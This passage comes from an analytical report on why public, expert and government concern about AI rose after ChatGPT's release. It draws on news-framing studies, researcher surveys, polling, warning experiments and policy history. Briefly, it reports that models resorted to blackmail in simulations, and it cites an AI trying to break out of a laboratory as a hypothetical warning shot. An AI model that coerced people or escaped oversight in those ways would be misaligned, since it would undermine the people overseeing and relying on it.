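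The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, an increase of about 6.4 times, although the figure in the paper's abstract is tenfold. Some of the rise may be because the researchers collected articles through Google, which may favour recent results. But the increase was too large and too widespread for this to be the main explanation. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection were published before the release, so many of that site's readers probably first saw regular coverage of AI in 2023.

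Articles containing at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% of the total to 44.8%. Multiplying these shares by the monthly averages gives the number of such articles:

- before: 132 × 0.377 ≈ 50 a month
- after: 842 × 0.448 ≈ 377 a month

If the share of AI articles that were alarming had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 alarming articles each month after the release. Most of the increase in alarming articles therefore came from growth in AI coverage overall, and the rise in the alarming share added only about 60 a month.

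Even the change in share is an imperfect measure, because articles after the release mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average instead of 8.8, which gave danger language more chances to appear. The share of all labelled frames that concerned danger is a better measure, and it also rose, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The frame Warning became three times as common.

### What kinds of danger the articles described

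A sentence about danger can present AI as the threat or as the protection, such as a program that detects fraud. Two of the researchers therefore independently classified 200 randomly chosen danger sentences from each period. The table shows how many of the 200 each researcher put in each category, with the lower count first.

| What the sentence described | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
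| **AI as a source of danger** | **62–70** | **128–135** |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26–32 | 56–61 |
| Threat to humanity's existence | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| Crime and cheating | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Lost jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Specific reported cases | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| **AI in a positive role** | **56–58** | **29–35** |
| **Neutral or unclear** | **74–80** | **36–37** |

Among sentences chosen because they contained language about danger, AI was the source of the danger in 31% to 35% before the release and in 64% to 67.5% after it. More than half of the articles published after the release contained no such language.

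Ryazanov and colleagues found more references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" with no explanation of what might go wrong. These vague references grew more than sentences about threats to humanity's existence, which became more common but fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous. Readers may find an unexplained danger from a new technology harder to dismiss than a faulty speaker or a leaked recording.

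The articles also quoted people more often and made more mentions of executives, politicians and other leaders. Much of the new language about danger may therefore have come from the people quoted.

### Whether the press made AI seem human

Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of news sentences giving AI a human-like role, such as thinking or speaking, fell from 3.22% before ChatGPT's release to 2.33% after it. Coverage grew so much that the number of these sentences still rose, from 190 to 1,011. News stories might have caused alarm by describing chat models as if they had minds.

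The earlier share was high partly because it was fashionable to use image generators to show how celebrities might age. More than a fifth of the earlier sentences were about these images, with headlines about what "AI thinks" someone will look like at 70. After the release, reporters more often wrote that AI had "said" something. The method also misses some language that makes machines seem human, such as calling a chatbot "she", so the use of such language may not have declined.

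*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) identifies a "Human-Like" theme in British news about generative AI that was absent from news about big data. Reporters compared chat models to people, but these comparisons did not make up a growing share of AI coverage in the months when alarm rose.

Mentions of artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, followed a similar pattern. They appeared in about 1.9% of AI articles in both periods, but the number of these articles rose from 15 to 100, so an ordinary news reader would have come across the idea much more often.

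### Sweden, India and elsewhere

Swedish newspapers also published more about the risks of AI after ChatGPT's release, but mostly about immediate ones. Bruinsma and colleagues searched opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were mainly about AI. Of these, 31 addressed short-term risks such as biased police software, 11 addressed long-term or hypothetical risks including extinction, and 32 addressed no particular risk. From January 2023, pieces on short-term risks increased most, while those on long-term risks increased more modestly.

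In the Swedish study, university researchers wrote 31 of the opinion pieces and politicians wrote 14. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on that subject. With so few articles, one author can noticeably affect the results, and opinion pages are not a good measure of ordinary reporting. Still, the study suggests that talk of risk can increase without more talk of catastrophe.

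News about AI is more negative in North America than elsewhere, but so is news about other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared articles published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models judged the tone of each article and the lesson it conveyed. The articles on other subjects had matched a search for AI but were mainly about something else.

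| Share of articles that were negative | About AI | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| Other three regions | 12.8–14.7% | 14.9–24.5% |

In North America, articles about AI were less negative than the others. They were still 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, such as a warning about greed or bias. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for the difference in tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because warning about AI can itself make an article negative.

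Coverage of AI can be heavy without being gloomy, as in India. The five Indian sites in Ryazanov and colleagues' collection published about ten times as much on AI after ChatGPT's release, a larger increase than the average. Yet Piper and Pearman found Indian coverage of AI much less negative than North American. A general habit of negative reporting could help explain why Americans worry more about AI than people in some other countries. But such habits presumably change slowly, so they can't by themselves explain why Americans became more worried in 2023.

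### How news can enlarge or reduce a risk

In the social amplification framework that Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, most people learn about a hazard from others rather than from experience. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends all choose what information to pass on and how to interpret it, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The effect depends on the amount of information, how much people dispute it, how dramatically they present it and what it symbolises. Public reactions can then have further consequences, such as lost sales or new rules, which reporters also cover.

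News coverage mostly made voice assistants seem less risky. When Alexa laughed unprompted, for example, reporters could pass on Amazon's ordinary explanation. The 2019 stories about recordings did make one risk seem larger, but it was a risk to privacy.

Coverage of chat models had several features that make a risk seem larger. There was far more of it than for voice assistants, experts disagreed in public, Sydney's messages to a reporter were dramatic, and the comparisons were more frightening. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of three leading newspapers, one each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. All three compared AI with nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. They also commonly presented its arrival as inevitable but its course as uncertain, which would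 tend to make a hazard seem uncontrollable and poorly understood.

The framework is better at describing such a process than at predicting one. Researchers can call almost any rise in worry "amplification" once it has happened. Calling it amplification also assumes that the press departed from a correct level of concern, and experts do not agree on what that level is for AI. Newspapers may have exaggerated the danger in 2023 or paid it too little attention before.

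### Whether coverage led opinion

Research on agenda-setting, the influence of news on what people consider important, offers some support for the idea that coverage came first. In the classic version of the theory, news affects which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time. The effect did not appear for issues with little coverage. They also cite doubts about whether news media still have this power, now that people can choose sources that match their interests.

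Monmouth's polls fit the classic version fairly well, except that fear for human survival grew. By January 2023, people had heard much more about AI than in 2015 but were no more pessimistic about it overall.

The rise in public concern that followed is harder to explain by the amount of coverage alone. Coverage began to climb around the end of November 2022, Pew found no rise in concern in mid-December, and concern had jumped by the following summer. This order is consistent with news influencing opinion after a delay. But in the same months ChatGPT was gaining users, Microsoft and OpenAI were releasing new systems, and researchers were signing open letters, all of which could also have raised concern. Ryazanov and colleagues compared two six-month periods, so their results don't show whether danger language increased before or after people became worried.

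Public interest may also have increased coverage. Google searches for AI rose at about the same time as the number of articles, and editors tend to publish more on subjects that readers are looking up. Bareis (2026) argues in *Ask Me Anything* that technology companies, journalists and the public drove one another's excitement. The study covers company websites, statements by prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Companies supplied some of the frightening language. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the move to a world with superintelligence, or machines far more capable than people, as perhaps the most important, hopeful "and scary" project in history.

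Bareis interprets selected texts and does not measure their effect on readers. Researchers would need frequent surveys of concern and monthly counts of alarming articles to tell whether the concern or the articles came first, and Pew asked its question only about once a year. The case that the press caused concern therefore rests partly on ruling out direct experience, since worried people who had never used a chat model must have heard about the danger from news, social media or other people.

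### An experiment with alarming articles

An experiment can show whether reading about AI changes people's views. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly gave each of them one of five packets of articles. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages, and the researchers kept data only from the 815 who passed a comprehension test.

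Four packets contained neutral explanations, two of large language models and two of recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, one version described the technology in human terms and the other avoided doing so. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called Doomsday, combined part of a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and a company's research on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

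To judge the results, Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = p(data | there is an effect) / p(data | there is no effect)

A value above 3 counts as moderate evidence for an effect, and one above 10 as strong evidence. A value below 1/3 counts as evidence against an effect, and values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive.

Humanlike wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two subjects, they found evidence against an effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI. The result on the remaining measure was inconclusive.

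The Doomsday packet made participants less positive about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive. The table compares the average changes on these five-point scales.

| Measure | Four neutral packets | Doomsday packet |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.05 to +0.13 | −0.40 |
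| Testing can make AI safe | +0.13 to +0.27 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.75 to −0.29 | −0.14 |

For the last two measures, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading, so the differences between packets are more informative than the changes within each one. Agreement that humans may lose control fell least among readers of the Doomsday packet, so the packet may have affected this fear too. Agreement fell by 0.29 to 0.41 among people who read about language models, compared with 0.69 to 0.75 among those who read about recommendation systems. Even a neutral account of a language model may leave readers more worried about control than an account of a familiar product does, though the researchers did not test this difference.

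These results make news coverage a plausible cause of alarm, mainly through what it reported rather than by describing machines as people. A shift of 0.4 points after one session is substantial, and in 2023 people could read such articles for months. But participants read three alarming articles in a row, with a test after each, whereas most people skim a mixture of stories. The study also measured opinions immediately, so the effect could have faded within days.

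The experiment can't separate the influence of journalists from that of the people they quoted, because the Doomsday packet consisted largely of warnings from researchers. If readers were responding to the authority of someone like Hinton, news coverage may have mattered mostly as a way for experts to reach the public.

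## Expert warnings and the response of governments

If news stories alarmed people mainly by reporting what experts said, experts may have become more frightened after ChatGPT's release, or they may have begun to say publicly what they had believed for years. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so their surveys help distinguish between these explanations.

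### What AI researchers believed

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The second, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), covered the same conferences and closed on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023, which added three more conferences and a journal.

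Each survey asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (human-level AI). Respondents then assumed that such machines would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
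| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

The expected date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, while the estimate of danger changed little. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those 14 months and showed that some abilities had arrived earlier than expected. In 2016, for example, researchers expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026.

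The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome rose between 2016 and 2022 because more researchers gave very high answers, a change the median does not show. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) called this group "the new big black bar of doom" on the chart. The group appeared before ChatGPT, and the mean fell again afterwards. The median answers to two questions specifically about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power were also the same in 2022 and 2023, at 5% for one and 10% for the other.

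Researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but they did not become more pessimistic about what it would do. The shorter timeline could still be a good reason for more concern, since most people care more about a 5% chance of catastrophe if it may come within their working lives. Support for safety research had risen by 20 points before the public could use ChatGPT.

Most of the researchers invited to these surveys did not reply. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce a letter from a much earlier survey, in which they told prominent researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only if nearly everybody answered. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping their invitations vague about the subject. In 2016 they also compared respondents with a random sample of people who hadn't replied and found only small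 differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin.

The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, researchers who gave a year for each probability put human-level AI 17 years away on average, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The forecasts are therefore weak evidence of when anything will happen. The changes between surveys are more reliable, because the wording stayed almost the same and researchers from the two original conferences held much the same views in 2023 as the wider sample.

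The public's views of AI differed from those of the typical expert. The 2025 version of *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 short scenarios from a set of 71, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall judgement of AI.

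In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers also said that public concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The experts who warned the public therefore did not represent the field as a whole, though the median estimate of a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction is still cause for concern.

### When experts spoke out

Prominent people had warned about AI long before ChatGPT. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. Its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had both recently described AI as a threat to humanity. These warnings may have added to the latent concern that Monmouth University found that spring, but no wider alarm followed.

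Three more warnings came in the spring of 2023:

- On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.
- On 1 May, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

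Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the May statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists among them Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The heads of an industry rarely say that their own product might kill everyone. The day after the statement's release, The Conversation wrote that news outlets around the world were "plastered" with the story.

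The next table sets these warnings among the American polls.

| Date | Warning or poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Pew | 38% more concerned than excited about AI |
| Late January 2023 | Monmouth | 55% worried about human existence |
| **22 March** | **Letter calling for a pause** | |
| 3 April | YouGov | 46% concerned that AI would end the human race |
| 14 April | Rethink Priorities | 8% worried a lot in daily life |
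| April and May | AIMS | 58.7% thought AI may harm them personally |
| **1 May** | **Hinton's departure from Google** | |
| **30 May** | **Statement on extinction** | |
| June | Rethink Priorities | 8% worried a lot in daily life |
| Summer | Pew | 52% more concerned than excited about AI |
| 20 November | YouGov | 43% concerned that AI would end the human race |

None of the three warnings can explain the 11-point rise Monmouth found in worry that AI could threaten human existence, because the poll came first. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) already discussed the result in February.

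Hinton's departure and the extinction statement probably did little to spread fear of extinction. Both came between YouGov's two polls, and the share of respondents concerned that AI would end the human race was slightly lower in the second. Both also came between the two Rethink Priorities polls, which found no change in the share who worried a lot. Fear could have risen in June and faded by November, but a brief rise would not explain a level of general concern that lasted for years.

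The pause letter could more plausibly have contributed to public alarm, because it came before the AIMS survey found a greater sense of threat and before Pew recorded its jump in general concern. But it appeared five weeks after Sydney's conversation with Kevin Roose and just after GPT-4's release, and no poll separates the effects of the three. YouGov also has no comparable figure from before the letter.

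Many people agreed with the experts' May statement when pollsters showed it to them. Kestin and Soares cite a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023 in which 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. As with the polls on careful management of AI, people may have agreed without being very worried.

### Whether warnings change minds

Critics of the warnings argued that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI was already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that called such talk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. This argument assumes that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others.

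*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction. The 10,800 participants were mostly in the United States, with some in Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

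Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
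| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of these six numbers are positive, but they should be negative if warnings crowded out concern about present harms. Only the first was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they tested. The one decrease narrowly missed significance and did not recur. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

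These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are less informative about institutions, which do have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether warnings affect research funding, official agendas and which experts regulators consult. Many participants had presumably heard such warnings before the experiments took place in 2024, so the headlines may have had less effect than they would have in early 2023.

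People may also change how they rate a risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because they can't connect such messages with their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

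A longer and more personal encounter with an expert may have more effect. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded.

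The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose among seven ranges of probability, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Those who knew least about the subject changed most:

| Previous knowledge of the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
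|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its first estimates were ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The pattern by level of knowledge is still plausible, and it suggests that warnings most affect people who have not heard them before. There were far more such people in early 2023 than in 2026.

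### Counting government attention

Government attention is the third part of public alarm, and it rose sharply in 2023. The best counts come from the *AI Index Report 2024*, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*, all published by Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University. The 2025 edition changed how it counted mentions of AI and revised the number of bills, so the table lists the two sets of figures separately.

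| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of AI in the world's legislatures (2024 edition) | 1,247 | 2,175 | | |
| The same (2025 edition) | | 1,557 | 1,889 | |
| AI bills proposed in the US Congress (2024 edition) | 88 | 181 | | |
| The same (2025 edition) | | 171 | 221 | |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | | 102 |
| AI laws passed by US states | | 49 | 131 | 150 |

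Mentions of AI rose by 74% in 2023, the number of proposed federal bills doubled, and the number of witnesses Congress heard on AI grew sevenfold. In 2017, when almost half of American adults used a voice assistant, Congress heard five such witnesses all year. Concern in Pew's surveys and the number of alarming articles also rose in 2023, so all three parts of public alarm were present.

Public discussion of AI led to few federal laws. Congress passed four of the 221 AI bills proposed in 2024. The states passed far more, but these counts weight minor amendments and major laws equally, and they include laws that promote AI as well as laws that restrict it. Montana's 2025 law, for example, protects people's right to own and use computing equipment.

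### From disclosure rules to general-purpose models

Before 2022, governments mostly treated talking machines as a consumer issue and regulated voice assistants under existing laws. Rules written specifically for conversational programs aimed to prevent deception. In 2018 California banned people from using undisclosed bots online to mislead someone into buying something or to influence their vote. Google similarly promised that Duplex would identify itself.

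The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The draft set rules according to what a system would be used for, with the strictest for areas such as hiring and policing. An ordinary chatbot would mainly have had to make clear that it was a machine. This approach suited programs with one purpose, but the same chat model could write a poem, screen job applicants or give medical advice.

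Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that included separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, which meant the law would cover what a model could do as well as what a customer used it for. These duties took effect in August 2025. According to Stanford HAI, they include disclosing information about the models, and assessing and reducing risks from those that could cause large-scale harm.

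Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of advanced models to report to the government. The order also called for guidance on labelling AI-generated content and for work on privacy, civil rights and employment.

In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States set up the first government AI safety institutes that month, and other governments promised their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

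The expert warnings had a more visible influence on these officials than on the public. Officials had not needed to discuss human extinction to deal with Siri's recordings, but *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the Parliament.

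Not all politicians accepted this emphasis. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee still thought a catastrophe was possible.

Much of the American response did not last. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and, in a new order, told agencies to remove barriers to AI development. The next month, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported at a summit in Paris. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

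Public concern had stayed level in Pew's surveys, so federal policy changed because the government did, not because people had stopped worrying.

Governments also continued the older approach of requiring disclosure. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the same of companion chatbots, along with procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Disclosure remains the usual remedy when people might mistake a machine for a person, but it does not address job losses or loss of control.

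### Were governments already moving?

Governments might have acted even without ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's 2025 count of AI laws passed each year in 116 countries and territories rose from one in 2016 to 30 in 2023 and 40 in 2024, but the highest count was in 2022. Almost all of that year's laws must have been in preparation before ChatGPT came out. The EU had proposed its AI Act 19 months before the release, and national governments were already discussing adding general-purpose systems to it.

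The steady growth in AI legislation can be explained without ChatGPT. But that growth does not explain why the number of congressional witnesses rose from 18 to 131 in one year, or why there was a summit about catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI also dates the acceleration in hearings to the arrival of widely used generative AI. ChatGPT and expert warnings seem to have changed the urgency and subject of work that some governments had already started.

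Public demand for regulation is a weaker explanation for the timing of Congress's hearings, because most Americans already wanted regulation in 2017. In a Morning Consult poll that year, cited by Stein-Perlman, 71% favoured national regulation of AI. In January 2023, 55% told Monmouth that they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The second question proposed something more specific, so the lower figure need not mean that support had fallen.

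### Did the warnings serve the companies?

Another objection is that AI companies encouraged the fear because it helped them, partly by making their products sound powerful. The Conversation argued in its article on the extinction statement that established companies also had a commercial reason to support regulation. Competitors could copy the methods behind ChatGPT, and a leaked memo, supposedly from Google, said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defence against rivals. A licensing system might have provided one, since small companies and open-source projects would find it harder to get a licence.

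AI companies did have a commercial incentive to warn about AI, but it can't explain why so many researchers were concerned. In the 2016 survey, before ChatGPT existed, 82% of respondents worked in universities, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5%. Hinton left Google before giving his warnings. The pause proposed in the open letter would have ended OpenAI's lead, although it could have helped a rival such as Musk, who signed the letter and was then setting up his own AI company.

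*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler account, in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. It accepts that companies can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but finds that they also worry about immediate harms, which can damage their brands.

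The witness lists of congressional hearings are another way to gauge company influence. Industry supplied 28% of the witnesses on AI in 2021–22 and 27% in 2023–24, so its share did not grow as the hearings multiplied. That share reached 37% in 2025, after the federal government had turned towards deregulation. A count of witnesses misses other ways companies can influence officials, including private meetings and lobbying.

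## Which warning signs the public notices

If the explanations for the alarm of 2023 are right, they should help predict which later warning signs people notice. A warning sign is an event or finding that gives evidence of a larger danger before it arrives. According to one well-known argument, no warning sign from AI will ever be clear enough for people to act on together.

### The fire alarm argument

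Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starting from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968), students answered a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who each sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

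If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance that at least one of them would report the smoke would have been

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 98%.

In fact only three groups in eight did, or 38%.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened of something harmless, so they act calm while checking how others react, and the others do the same. A fire alarm ends this by creating common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about the possible fire and knows that everyone else knows. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment.

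He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have no equivalent, because people will always be able to dispute the evidence that it is close:

- Even inventors misjudge their own progress. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away two years before he helped achieve it.
- The date depends on what the best-informed people can do, but everyone else judges by what they know themselves.
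- Work at the frontier always feels difficult, because companies pay experts to do what is barely possible. By the time better tools make a task easy, the experts have moved on to harder ones.
- Confident forecasts may have no model behind them. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading researchers for the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, tentatively.
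- An impressive feat can turn out to be easier than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned partly that chess does not require general intelligence.

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm for AGI from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as a fire alarm if people had agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had not, and AI has since passed many such tests without convincing most people that AGI is imminent.

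### Weak points in the argument

In the smoke experiment, the students who failed to report the smoke said they had decided it was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. The students did not say they had been embarrassed, and Latane and Darley preferred the explanation that other people's calm made the smoke seem harmless. If they were right, an alarm would have to change what people believe about the danger as well as make it acceptable to react.

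Other people's presence also matters less when the danger is obvious. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which participants could help a woman when a man became violent. When the man was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone helped, but only 6% of those with others did. When he was large and brutal, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with others helped. This finding supports both sides, because the danger from AI is ambiguous and people may well hold back for now, but they might not need an alarm to respond to an unmistakable accident.

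Yudkowsky also cited the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which a change of wording moved the expected date of full automation from 44 years away to 121. He took this as a sign that the researchers could not answer the question and were giving socially acceptable answers instead. But readers of the essay pointed out that the researchers who gave the later date had first estimated when several particular occupations would be automated. They may have put "all occupations" after the latest of those.

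His forecast about the public was partly wrong. He expected that any general panic would be unrelated to real progress, set off by a Hollywood film and "focused on relatively trivial dangers". But public concern rose in 2023 after a real advance, and at about the same time AI researchers brought their forecasts of human-level AI forward by 13 years. His main claim has held up better, since experts still disagreed about the danger after ChatGPT.

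### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, accepted that people are less cautious when others are watching but doubted that they need a fire alarm. She first pointed out that people often ignore real alarms (Grace 2021). In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even while an alarm rang. In another filmed test, people waited for someone to tell them what to do, then readily obeyed a person in a safety vest.

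Grace argued that when alarms do work, common knowledge is only one possible reason. They may also work because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, have the backing of an authority, or give a nervous person something to point to other than their own judgement. People worried about AI can already point to evidence such as the median researcher's 5% estimate of a catastrophic outcome.

In Grace's own model, concern spreads gradually. Someone mentions a worry casually, others respond, and those who are still concerned look for more evidence. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it, and each person who speaks up makes it less embarrassing for the next. Society responded to ozone damage in roughly this way. A few people investigated, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

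The ozone case shows that people can act on uncertain evidence, but it comes from a list of risks that people did take seriously. Risks that everyone ignored are harder to recall, so the list can't show how often this process works. Grace also conceded that the process does not look obviously adequate for AI. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the version of Grace's essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that Yudkowsky would probably agree that natural alarms are rare, and that his point was that their absence is harmful.

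American opinion has not closely matched either account. Concern was flat until the end of 2022, jumped within eight months and then levelled off. Grace's model suggests a longer rise. Lawmaking fits that model better, since US states passed more AI laws each year from 2023 to 2025.

Grace also suggested that a warning from a respected person works more like a fire alarm than a technical advance does, because someone else takes responsibility for judging the danger. The 2023 statement on extinction was a good test of this idea. Officials quoted it, but fear of extinction among the American public was no higher that November than in April.

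### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied the similar question of why some disasters change what governments pay attention to. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) trace the term "focusing event" to John Kingdon, who used it in 1984 for a crisis or symbol that draws attention to a problem. Statistics alone often fail to draw that attention, and Kingdon thought problems needed "a little push".

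Thomas Birkland made the idea easier to test. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a potential focusing event has five parts:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or community.
- The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

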